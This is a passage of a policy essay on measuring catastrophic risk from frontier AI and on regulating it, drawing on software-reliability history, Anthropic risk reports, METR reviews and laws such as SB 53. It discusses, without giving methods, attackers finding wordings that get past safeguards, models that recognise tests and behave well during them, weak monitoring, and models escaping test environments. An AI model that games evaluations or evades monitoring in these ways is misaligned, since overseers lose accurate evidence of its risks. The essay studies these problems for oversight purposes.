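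Attackers are the biggest obstacle to measuring this risk because they do not choose prompts at random. Suppose one wording in a trillion gets past a model's safeguards. Three million random trials would have about a 3 in a million chance of including it. But an attacker who finds it by deliberate search can post it online, and the safeguards will then fail every time someone uses it. Developers can hire people to search in the same way, but if those people find nothing, the developers still cannot calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many other approaches a more patient attacker might try.

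The model could also act as an adversary. If it recognises tests and behaves well during them, a million more tests add very little evidence about how it behaves outside them.

### What software engineers found in 1993

Engineers met a similar problem when computers began to fly aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to verify a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour mission. A system that reliable fails on average once in about 10^10 hours. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and a single failure is too few for a confident estimate.

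The two NASA researchers then examined shortcuts, such as fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In an experiment they reanalysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would reach the target after removing 23 bugs, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. Developers who patch each new way around a model's safeguards are in a similar position. They can show that the model is improving, but they can't tell from the improvement how many ways around the safeguards remain to be found.

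The other shortcut is redundancy. If three teams write separate versions of a program, and each version fails independently on one input in a million, two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. If shared failures occur once in 10^7 hours, even a century of testing has a 92% chance of revealing none.

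The result matters for AI because developers rely on layers of safeguards. A model might refuse a dangerous request, a filter might block the answer and a monitor might alert staff. If each layer misses one attack in 1,000, independently of the others, all three miss one in a billion. But a phrasing that gets past the model may also get past a filter trained on similar data. If a tenth of the attacks that get past the first layer also get past the other two, all three miss one in 10,000.

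Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked how much confidence a clean record justifies. If testers start out treating every failure rate as equally plausible and then see no failures for a time t0, the chance of no failures over a further time t is:

P(no failures for a further t) = t0 / (t0 + t)

A system that has gone 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of going another 1,000. Its chance of going a further billion hours without failure is about one in a million. Greater confidence requires another reason, such as knowledge of how the engineers designed and checked the system.

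According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, but also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Butler and Finelli disliked both of the options they thought engineers were left with, which were to accept a less demanding target or to give up on proving reliability by experiment.

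Yet scheduled air travel is very safe, as Strigini (2025) points out, so engineers can evidently reach a level of safety they cannot prove in advance. Aviation regulators have good reasons for confidence besides testing: decades of flights, thorough accident investigations and designs that change slowly. Frontier AI has none of these to the same degree.

### Argument in place of measurement

A developer that cannot measure catastrophic risk directly can combine indirect evidence into an argument about it. Anthropic has published the most developed example. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". A talk about this kind of work, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, describes the method. The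 team defended a few dozen small claims about the model and its monitoring, then wrote a couple of pages on each of nine pathways to harm, explaining why the evidence made it unlikely.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, organises its section on misalignment around eight claims. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. One claim is that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is "very unlikely", and four lines of evidence support it:

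- Anthropic's experience with its earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely.
- Experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour make it somewhat unlikely.
- The training of these particular models was somewhat unlikely to cause it.
- An assessment of the finished models makes it unlikely.

It is reasonable to combine several findings of "unlikely" into one of "very unlikely" if the lines of evidence are largely independent. If each of four independent lines reduced the odds of misalignment fivefold, together they would reduce them 625-fold. If all four shared the same flaw, the reduction might be little more than fivefold. Models' ability to recognise tests could create such a flaw, because it could make both the experience with earlier models and the assessment of the new ones misleading. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument, along with the possibility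 that capabilities change suddenly as models get larger. Butler and Finelli found the same difficulty with shared flaws in redundant software.

### Risk models and expert estimates

A risk model breaks a catastrophe into steps and assigns a number to each. In an invented example, 25 groups consider a biological attack each year, 20% of them turn to an AI model for help, safeguards fail 1% of the time, and the AI model's help raises the chance of success by two percentage points. Multiplying these gives 25 × 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.001 additional successful attacks a year, or one every thousand years.

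The precision is misleading. If each of the four figures could be three times too high or too low, the true answer could be anywhere from one attack every 12 years to one every 81,000 years. The model can still help find which step matters most, and two people who disagree about the total can see where they differ. But the model leaves out any route to an attack that its designers did not think of, and experts have to guess several of the numbers.

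Asking more people does not necessarily improve the guesses. In May 2026, METR explained why Anthropic's survey of its staff was weak evidence about the risk from automated research. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, the questions were poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR's earlier research had also found that people have trouble giving calibrated answers to such surveys.

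Figures for safeguards can be just as unreliable. A commentary on the August report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed it had failed for 11 months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic then raised its rating of chemical and biological risk for that period. Anyone who put the filters' assumed reliability into a risk model during those months would have used the wrong number.

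### Thresholds for acceptable risk

An explicit risk threshold, such as Buhl and colleagues' one in ten million, sets the probability and severity of harm that society will accept. In 2024, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung recommended that companies define such thresholds but not base release decisions directly on them, because risk estimates are too unreliable. They recommended that companies instead use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those. This gives each capability threshold a reason, rather than leaving it arbitrary, but it also means that release decisions again depend mainly on a proxy for risk.

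A capability threshold can be hard to apply when the estimate is close to it. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. The company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

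In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had updated this threshold since its previous report. A regulator could stop a developer from moving its own threshold, but would still have to decide what to do about an estimate of 1.97.

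### METR's review of the misalignment argument

The clearest test so far of whether outsiders can check such an argument came on 20 October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" in its previous report.

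The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's feedback.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe this way, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. The first reason will weaken as models improve, even if the safeguards stay as good as they are now.

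The reviewers nonetheless judged the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. They were not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version itself contained warning signs, including a case, listed in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

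Doubt about whether a method would detect high risk is a serious criticism, because even a long and careful report is weak evidence of low risk if a developer with dangerous models could have written much the same one. In a hypothetical case, a reader is 90% sure that the risk is low before reading a developer's report. If a low-risk developer would produce a reassuring report 90% of the time and a high-risk developer 60% of the time, reading such a report raises the reader's confidence only to 93%. If a high-risk developer could produce one just 5% of the time, confidence would rise to 99.4%.

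METR's review in May had followed a similar pattern. METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report. It was persuaded by other information, including its own evaluations and the lack of any public reports that the model had automated a key field.

### Proxies or trust?

These reviews suggest that, contrary to the objection, there is some middle ground between relying on proxies and trusting the company. METR assessed Anthropic's misalignment argument without applying a pass mark or taking the company's word for it. It accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the support for it and identified monitoring as a weak point. A company that only had to pass a named test would not have received that criticism.

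Both dangers remain, though. METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, which people judge partly from tests that go out of date. The reviewers also depended on what Anthropic had put in its internal report. So an outcome duty still involves proxies and trust, but reviewers can question the proxies, and the trust can be limited. How much this helps depends on the reviewers' access and on what happens when they remain unconvinced.

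### Reviewers with access

Anthropic has since given METR much more access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the company announced the change on 15 October. Six METR staff received almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, along with company hardware and office space. Anthropic gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis.

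More access reduced the reviewers' dependence on Anthropic, but readers still have to trust the reviewers. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that it had relied on redacted material, but outsiders cannot check its reasoning. A regulator with legal powers could read the full version, so this problem is worse for the public than for the state.

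Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even with access to it, researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to put it together. They were unsure even though they were studying how fast research was speeding up, which is much easier to observe than the probability of a catastrophe.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR lacks the staff, independence and authority to check Anthropic. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that its research centre also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this unfavourably with the rules for company auditors. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, although Dario Amodei had likened embedded evaluators to bank supervisors.

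These are objections to a voluntary arrangement, and a legislature could meet most of them by guaranteeing access, banning conflicts of interest and funding reviewers through a levy on developers. It would be harder to find enough reviewers who understand the models and have never worked or socialised with the people who build them.

METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company more promising than a single assessment of each model at release. Periodic assessments can cover internal models and monitoring, which a test of one finished product would miss.

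### Who loses when the evidence is inconclusive?

If the developer bears the burden of proof, inconclusive evidence counts against the developer, although the risk is no easier to measure. Under an ordinary duty, the regulator might have to prove that a model is too dangerous, which it could rarely do before an accident.

METR's October verdict shows how uncomfortable this would be in practice. A regulator who agreed with it would believe that the risk was probably low but that the developer had failed to show this. Blocking the release would deny the public the benefits of a model that was probably safe, but approving it would show developers that an inadequate argument was good enough.

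The regulator could instead approve the model for limited uses and set a deadline for fixing named weaknesses, such as inadequate monitoring. This would keep some pressure on the developer without treating every gap in the argument as proof of danger, but it would also leave a lot to the regulator's discretion.

### Liability after the harm

Liability avoids some of the measurement problem because a court acts after harm occurs. Only the developer has to estimate the probability of harm in advance, and it knows the most about the model and would pay for a mistake. This works reasonably well when the company can afford the damages.

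A catastrophe could cost more than the developer responsible is worth. If a developer worth $500 billion causes $5 trillion of damage, it can pay at most a tenth. If the chance of that is 0.1%, the expected harm is $5 billion, but the developer's expected bill is at most $500 million. The developer would therefore lose money by spending $1 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $5 billion of expected harm. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, but insurers would have to price the same rare risk that regulators cannot measure.

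### Claiming less

Developers can also make claims that their evidence can support. Strigini recalls that in the 1980s Bev Littlewood asked how Airbus had gone from a requirement of a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight to a claim that it had met that requirement. Writing out the probabilistic argument for such a claim can show that the claim is outlandish. Strigini adds that a similar but more modest claim might still be provable, usually once someone has gathered the evidence the argument turned out to need.

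A developer that cannot show that a model will never help a terrorist might show something narrower. For example, it might claim that its staff would notice most misuse attempts within a day over the next three months, with 1,000 vetted users and complete logs. Reviewers could test this by having people pose as attackers. The claim would expire before the model or its users had changed much, and the developer would need new evidence to renew it.

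Restricting use also makes a statistical bound more informative. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a model that has completed 3 million trials without a failure has only an even chance of completing another 3 million uses without one. If the developer first allows 300,000 uses, the chance of no failure is 91%. If none occurs, the developer can count those uses as further evidence and allow more.

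In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop asks whether safety-critical systems need extreme reliability that nobody can demonstrate. Protections outside the software can prevent a failure from causing an accident, and engineers can correct faults after they appear. A 9% chance of failure is therefore tolerable if the result is a bad answer that staff can catch and learn from, but not if it could be a catastrophe. A regulator could rely on gradual release for faults that developers can correct. It could also require separate evidence, such as capability tests or physical limits on what the model can reach, that the model cannot cause irreversible harm at the current stage of release.

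## How have duties that leave the method open worked in practice?

Regulators used duties that leave the method open for buildings, banks, military aircraft and meat plants long before anyone proposed them for frontier AI. The goals mostly outlasted changes in technology and business. The failures came when companies missed the goals and nobody noticed or acted, often for years.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

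In the early 1990s, New Zealand replaced a prescriptive building code with a performance-based one. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) reports that a review had found the old system expensive and that it left builders little room to use cheaper methods. The Building Act 1991 set broad objectives, such as protecting health and safety. Builders could follow one of the old standards and automatically comply, or propose an "alternative solution" and persuade the local council that it met the code. *Best Practice Regulation* (Mumford, 2011) calls the regime a uniquely pure application of the performance-based approach, since other countries' building codes stayed fairly prescriptive.

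Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* describes what builders did next. From the mid-1990s, they put up many Mediterranean-style houses, which had no eaves and so fitted more floor space onto a small plot. They covered the timber frame with a continuous skin of fibre cement, stucco or plaster-coated polystyrene, often without a drainage gap behind it. From 1995, the timber was often untreated. New Zealand is wetter than the Mediterranean, and its winds drive rain into cracks and joints. Water got behind the skin, could not drain away and rotted the frame.

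The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated in 2009 that about 42,000 homes had the problem, within a range of 22,000 to 89,000. It put the total cost of fixing them at NZ$11.3 billion, or about NZ$269,000 per home. Layton warns against treating this total as the net cost of the reform. The total is only NZ$5.6 billion in 1991 prices, some homes would have leaked under the old code too, and the new code had benefits. Layton thinks it is just conceivable that the reform did more good than harm.

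May and the official inquiries he draws on found several causes, some in the code's open design and others in weak inspection.

| Cause | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|
| The code had no objective about providing shelter and little detail on keeping out moisture | Open design |
| Builders had no approved method for making buildings watertight | Open design |
| Councils and private certifiers could not judge how the new cladding would perform | Both, because the open design required expertise that inspectors lacked |
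| The Act did not specify any inspections during construction | Weak inspection |
| Private certifiers had poor training, and the national authority vetted them inadequately | Weak inspection |
| Developers could look for a lenient council or certifier | Weak inspection |

May puts more of the blame on inspection. Similar cladding leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States, where the codes were more prescriptive. Vancouver banned the cladding until Canada updated its code, and American code-writers revised their requirements. In New Zealand, the first symptoms appeared in the mid-1990s, but the problem did not become a national crisis until 2002. May concludes that the leaks would probably have happened under the old code too, but officials would very likely have dealt with them sooner.

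New Zealand's leaky buildings complicate the claim that open-ended duties stay current. The goal in its building code did not go out of date, since, as Mumford points out, a building that leaked and suffered damage breached the code. Yet places with prescriptive codes adapted faster, because somebody noticed the failures and had a specific rule to change. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* attributes New Zealand's slow response partly to weak feedback from local councils and confusion about who was supposed to investigate failures.

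Mumford adds that this kind of regime relies on expert judgement, which typically takes at least ten years of demanding practice to develop. Few people have tested frontier AI models for that long.

In 2004, New Zealand replaced its 1991 building regime with one that was more conservative but still performance-based, rather than returning to its old prescriptive code, according to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*. Councils now needed accreditation to approve buildings. Private firms could apply too, but when Layton wrote, 69 councils had accreditation and no private firm did. Responsibility was still unclear in 2009, when a government review found that many designers thought builders had to make sure a building met the code, while many builders thought the council did.

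Liability did not make up for this either. Several large builders went into receivership, and insurers stopped covering certifiers. Councils often paid much of the bill because they were the only party left to sue. The government later offered to cover a quarter of approved repair costs. Mosley (2025) writes that the crisis is still causing costs, and that time limits on legal claims have weakened builders' incentives to do better.

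### Principles in the City of London

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, was the best-known supporter of principles-based regulation before the 2008 crisis. Its rulebook started from 11 broad principles, such as a duty to treat customers fairly.

The FSA's 2005 penalty against Citigroup shows the approach at its best. Citigroup's traders used a computer program to sell €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, then bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices. The trades disrupted several markets but broke no specific rule, because nobody had foreseen them. The FSA fined Citigroup £4 million under two of its principles, which required due care and adequate risk management, and made it give up £9.96 million in profit. According to *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008), a regulator with only detailed rules could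 not have taken this action.

Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, thought that principles could work well but identified seven paradoxes in how they operate.

| Paradox | What principles offer | What can happen instead |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation | General terms that suit many situations | The regulator's staff settle on one precise meaning, which firms may not know |
| Communication | Plain statements of purpose | A flood of guidance obscures the purpose, and lawyers read it differently from regulators |
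| Compliance | Freedom to choose a method | Firms play safe and copy one another |
| Enforcement | Power to act against unforeseen conduct | Weak enforcement makes principles look empty, while harsh enforcement makes firms demand detailed rules |
| Internal management | A larger role for compliance staff | The extra work overwhelms departments that were already weak |
| Ethics | Attention to the right thing to do | Firms calculate whether they can get away with a breach |
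| Trust | Better relations between firms and regulators | Principles fail because they need that trust from the start |

People can come to treat guidance as rules even when nobody intends it. The London Stock Exchange's rules for its junior market set no minimum percentage of shares that a company had to offer the public, but the exchange's staff expected at least 10%. Regular advisers knew this, but a newcomer could not have learned it from the rules. The FSA gave guidance on treating customers fairly in speeches, policy papers and other documents, and compliance officers studied every speech for hints of a change. The FSA's rulebook still ran to several thousand pages.

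Once firms treat guidance as binding, it can go out of date much as a prescriptive rule can, although a regulator can usually change guidance without waiting for a legislature. The FSA partly addressed this problem by endorsing some guidance written by industry groups and saying that it would not punish a firm for departing from it. Following the guidance gave a firm some protection from enforcement, so cautious firms could rely on it while others remained free to try new methods.

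Firms also became conservative because they could not predict which methods the regulator would accept. Many hired consultants, who sold them all similar systems. The same could happen in AI. If a regulator accepted one developer's safety case, others would have good reason to copy its tests and filters, even if they had better ideas. An attack that got past one company's safeguards might then work against all the others.

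Black notes that detailed rules can have the same problems. Firms also calculate the cost of breaching detailed rules, and critics have accused Canadian securities regulators, who enforce a detailed rulebook, of being lax.

### What failed before the 2008 crisis

The FSA's supervision of large banks failed badly. Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, suffered a run in 2007. The FSA was supposed to be monitoring it on a "close and continuous" basis, but *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2010) reports that the monitoring was remote and occasional, and that most of the FSA did not know this.

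The FSA was intrusive in one area and deferential in another under the same rulebook, so the principles themselves do not explain the failure well. It made firms that sold products to the public demonstrate fair treatment at every stage, from product design to complaints, and required them to send people posing as customers to check on their sales staff. When firms offered surveys showing that customers were satisfied, the FSA objected that a customer could be happy with an unsuitable product. With large banks, it mostly checked that they had proper procedures and reporting lines, and left business strategy to their managers.

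Political pressure explains much of the difference. Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in 2008, told a parliamentary committee that politicians had pressed the regulator to be less intrusive. London was competing with New York for international banking but faced no comparable competition over sales to British households. Frontier AI developers are also large and internationally mobile, so an AI regulator could face similar pressure.

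After the crisis, the FSA kept its 11 principles but changed how it supervised firms. It employed 30% more supervisory staff and began interviewing candidates for senior jobs at financial firms. Between October 2008 and January 2010, it rejected 25 of the 332 people it interviewed. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, said that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". But he insisted that the FSA had adapted the approach rather than abandoned it, according to *People should be frightened of FSA, says Sants*.

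### A safety case that missed the danger

A goal-based duty usually requires a company to write a safety argument, which can become a formality. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2009) investigated the loss for the British government in *The Nimrod Review*. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft, with QinetiQ, another company, as independent adviser.

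The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, yet it missed the most important dangers, according to London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The people involved widely assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave wrote that the safety case had become "essentially a paperwork and 'tick-box' exercise", as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. A careful safety case would have found the fire risks and prevented the loss.

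The independent adviser did not prevent this, so outside review of an AI safety case is no guarantee either. A reviewer who already believes a model is safe may also read the argument to confirm that belief. The Ministry of Defence accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases and an independent airworthiness authority. Like New Zealand and the FSA, it kept the open-ended design and strengthened oversight.

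### Meat plants that write their own plans

American meat inspection is a closer precedent for California's SB 53, because both require companies to write and follow their own safety plans. It also shows how a fixed method can go out of date. For most of the twentieth century, government inspectors checked carcasses by sight, touch and smell, which cannot detect dangerous bacteria. In 1993, contaminated food from a restaurant chain killed four children and made about 400 people ill.

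From 1997, the government required meat and poultry plants to identify where contamination could occur, set limits at those points and monitor them. May reports that the industry liked the flexibility. But many inspectors lacked the training in microbiology to assess the plans, and some were confused about whether they should approve a plan or only verify that the plant followed it. One ConAgra plant had repeated problems from January 2001, and inspectors failed to act. In the summer of 2002, the company recalled 19 million pounds of meat linked to an E. coli outbreak.

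The meat regime had a safeguard that SB 53 lacks. Government laboratories tested samples for salmonella against an enforceable limit, so a plant with an impressive plan could still fail. The E. coli limits were only a guide, because scientists did not yet have the data to set firm ones. The evidence on AI catastrophes is weaker still, because nobody can measure the outcome directly.

### SB 53's first year

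SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It follows the "trust but verify" approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out before the legislature passed the law. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies check their claims.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this approach as a response to uncertainty. Legislators who act too early may lock in ineffective policies, but waiting may expose the public to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence that improves later laws. They call it a critical first step, but say California still needs to strengthen independent evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

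The first year supports their concern about incidents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that the law did not require companies to disclose the Hugging Face break-in or similar escapes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed within days. The public learned about the break-in because OpenAI chose to reveal it. The law was meant to gather evidence, and these incidents were some of the most useful evidence of the year.

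According to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of California's Attorney General.

Experts are also scarce, and companies and governments recruit from the same small group. Since working on the Carnegie report, one writer has joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53.

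### The complaint against OpenAI

In September 2026, a nonprofit watchdog called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the document that SB 53 requires. The company said it would assess each new model for risks of hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and give it a tier from one to three for each risk. Each tier would require particular safeguards. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, but the documents it published with them gave no tiers.

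OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach to serious risks. It said the newer document explains how its practices fit specific legal requirements. The Midas Project replied that the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, even though OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment in July.

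The two sides agree on most of the visible facts but disagree about whether the May document committed OpenAI to publishing tiers, and whether an assessment under a different policy can replace the promised one. OpenAI may also have assigned tiers internally without publishing them. Outsiders cannot check this from the published documents, but the Attorney General could ask for the records.

Having two frameworks carries a risk similar to the Nimrod's, whatever the legal answer. If staff make decisions under one document while another is legally enforceable, the company can keep the first up to date and let the second become a formality.

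The complaint also fits ARI's prediction, since it came from a watchdog that compared public documents. Such a comparison can reveal a missing tier, but not whether a published tier is right. The penalty is also modest, since three violations at up to $1 million each would cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

### How detailed should a framework be?

Singer and colleagues say the level of detail in frameworks is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. The OpenAI dispute shows why the choice is difficult. The Midas Project could identify a possible breach only because OpenAI had described a specific system of tiers. If OpenAI had written that it would "consider loss-of-control risks as appropriate", the group would have had almost nothing to check.

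SB 53 therefore gives developers a reason to be vague. If one developer makes 20 specific promises and another makes four, and each promise has a 5% chance of being broken in any year, the first should expect one violation a year and the second one every five years. If every violation brought the maximum fine, the more forthcoming developer would pay $1 million a year on average and the other $200,000. Black's cautious firms reacted to uncertainty by copying safe methods, but a cautious AI developer can also promise less.

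A state can counter this by setting a minimum level of detail. It could require every framework to specify the risks assessed, the levels at which the developer will act, what it will do at each level and what it will publish. The developer would still choose the tests and safeguards. This would make frameworks easier to compare and enforce, but the required headings could go out of date. A list written before July 2026 might have left out attacks by a developer's own models during testing.

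Detailed rules do less harm in a developer's framework than in a statute because the developer can change them quickly. According to Constantin, OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules by 24 August in response to the Hugging Face break-in about a month earlier. California did not recommend state-set standards until November.

Freedom to choose the method also lets a company loosen its own rules. In February 2026 Anthropic moved away from pass-or-fail thresholds. Whether that was an update or a retreat, it gave the company more room for judgement about its own models. In a report for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey counts holding developers to their safety commitments as a strength of compulsory transparency. SB 53 holds a developer to a commitment only until the developer changes it, and the developer must publish its reasons for the change but doesn't need anyone else to accept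 them.

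## Can fixed rules be revised fast enough?

OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules within about a month of the Hugging Face break-in. Legislatures rarely move that fast, and the argument against fixed rules depends on legislatures being slow. But they don't have to make every change themselves. They can let an agency update the rules, put a schedule for changes in the law, or define terms so that they adjust as the technology changes.

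| Mechanism | Who decides | Time to change a rule | Cost in certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act (EU) | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the member states object | Drafting, then three to six months of scrutiny | The number can change while a developer is planning a training run |
| Agency rulemaking | An agency, within limits the legislature sets | Months to years | Similar, plus the risk of lawsuits |
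| Yearly review (California) | A department recommends and the legislature decides | About a year after the recommendation | Very low |
| Code of practice (EU) | Experts draft it and the Commission approves it | About nine months for the first one | Low for companies that sign, higher for the rest |
| Technical standards | Standards bodies, staffed largely by industry experts | Years | Low once they exist |
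| Expiry date | The legislature, when the date arrives | Known in advance | Nobody knows what will replace the rule |
| Automatic indexing | The legislature, once | None | Very low |
| Definition relative to the best models | Nobody, since it follows the frontier | None | High, because coverage depends on rivals' models |

### A stopgap that three states copied

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models developers had to report and to update that definition regularly. A temporary threshold of 10^26 FLOP applied until the secretary issued a definition. In September 2024 the department proposed a reporting rule that kept the same threshold, but it never finished the rule. The temporary threshold was still in place when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

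The table below shows how old the figure was each time a state adopted it. The last column estimates how much compute a developer would have needed by then to match a 10^26-operation model from October 2023, if the amount needed fell threefold a year. That rate is near the low end of published estimates.

| Adoption | Age of the figure | Compute needed for the same capability |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 | New | 10^26 |
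| California, signed September 2025 | 23 months | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| New York, amended March 2026 | 29 months | 7 × 10^24 |
| Illinois, signed July 2026 | 33 months | 4.9 × 10^24 |

By this estimate, Illinois would have needed a threshold about 20 times lower to cover the same capability that its 10^26 threshold would have covered in 2023. Congress may adopt the same threshold. The Center for Data Innovation notes that a bipartisan House draft, the Great American AI Act, also uses 10^26.

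States sensibly copied each other so that developers would have only one number to plan around. But copying also makes that number harder to revise. If California alone moved to 10^25, its rule would no longer match those of New York and Illinois, so each state has a reason to wait for the others.

### California's yearly review

The March 2025 version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written by advisers to the state, called for thresholds to be "flexible and readily updated to avoid ossification", as quoted in BCLP's *From Veto to Victory*.

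The vetoed SB 1047 would have come closer to this than the law that replaced it. According to the California Legislature's summary, the bill would have required a state agency to issue regulations updating the definition of a covered model by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, with approval from a new board. The law that Newsom signed instead requires only a recommendation by that date.

SB 53 originally had a rulemaking power too, which let the Attorney General redefine which developers the bill covered. Legislators removed it to address opposition concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill, and other business groups wanted amendments. One plausible objection is that the Attorney General also enforces the law, so the same office would have decided whom it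 could sue. Legislators could have met that objection by giving the power to the Department of Technology. Instead, they let the department make yearly recommendations, which have no legal force unless the legislature passes a bill. When Newsom signed the law, his office listed these recommendations under "Responsiveness" (Governor of California, 2025).

The yearly review is also narrow. Under the statute, as the California Department of Technology reproduces it, the review covers three definitions: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so it does not require anyone to reconsider the harm test that may have kept the Hugging Face break-in outside the reporting duty.

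The department stopped taking public input for the first review on 1 June 2026. The break-in happened in July, and in December Anthropic disclosed how little compute its models used. The department can still consider both because it must assess "recent evidence", but nobody could raise them through the official form.

The department's first report is due on 1 January 2027, with another due each year after that, according to California's register of agency reports. The department does not appear to have published the first one by early December 2026. Singer and colleagues expect that early choices about which companies to cover will have lasting effects, so the first report could matter more than later ones.

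If the legislature acts on the report in 2027, the change will normally take effect on 1 January 2028, although a two-thirds vote can bring a law into force at once. Assuming the same threefold decline and a tolerance of one tenfold drift, the threshold's useful life ended around December 2025, about 2.1 years before the revision would take effect. The useful life was also about 2.1 years, so a threshold revised on that pattern would be out of date half the time.

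An agency with rulemaking power could revise the threshold faster. California gives the public at least 45 days to comment on a proposed regulation and normally requires the agency to finish within a year of its notice. With a lag of nine months, the threshold would be out of date 26% of the time. Developers might reasonably ask for another six months' notice so that the threshold does not change in the middle of a training run. The extra notice would raise the share to 37%.

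California has moved faster outside the yearly review. After a series of cyberattacks by AI agents, Newsom ordered new safety work in September 2026, and the state published a full set of recommendations about two months later, on 18 November. In the same order, he told agencies to speed up two new laws on independent verification and AI auditors, according to the Governor of California. The attacks gave officials a reason to hurry that the yearly review did not. But if a state waits for an incident before revising its rules, and the first serious incident is a catastrophe, the revision will come too late.

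### Europe's unused power

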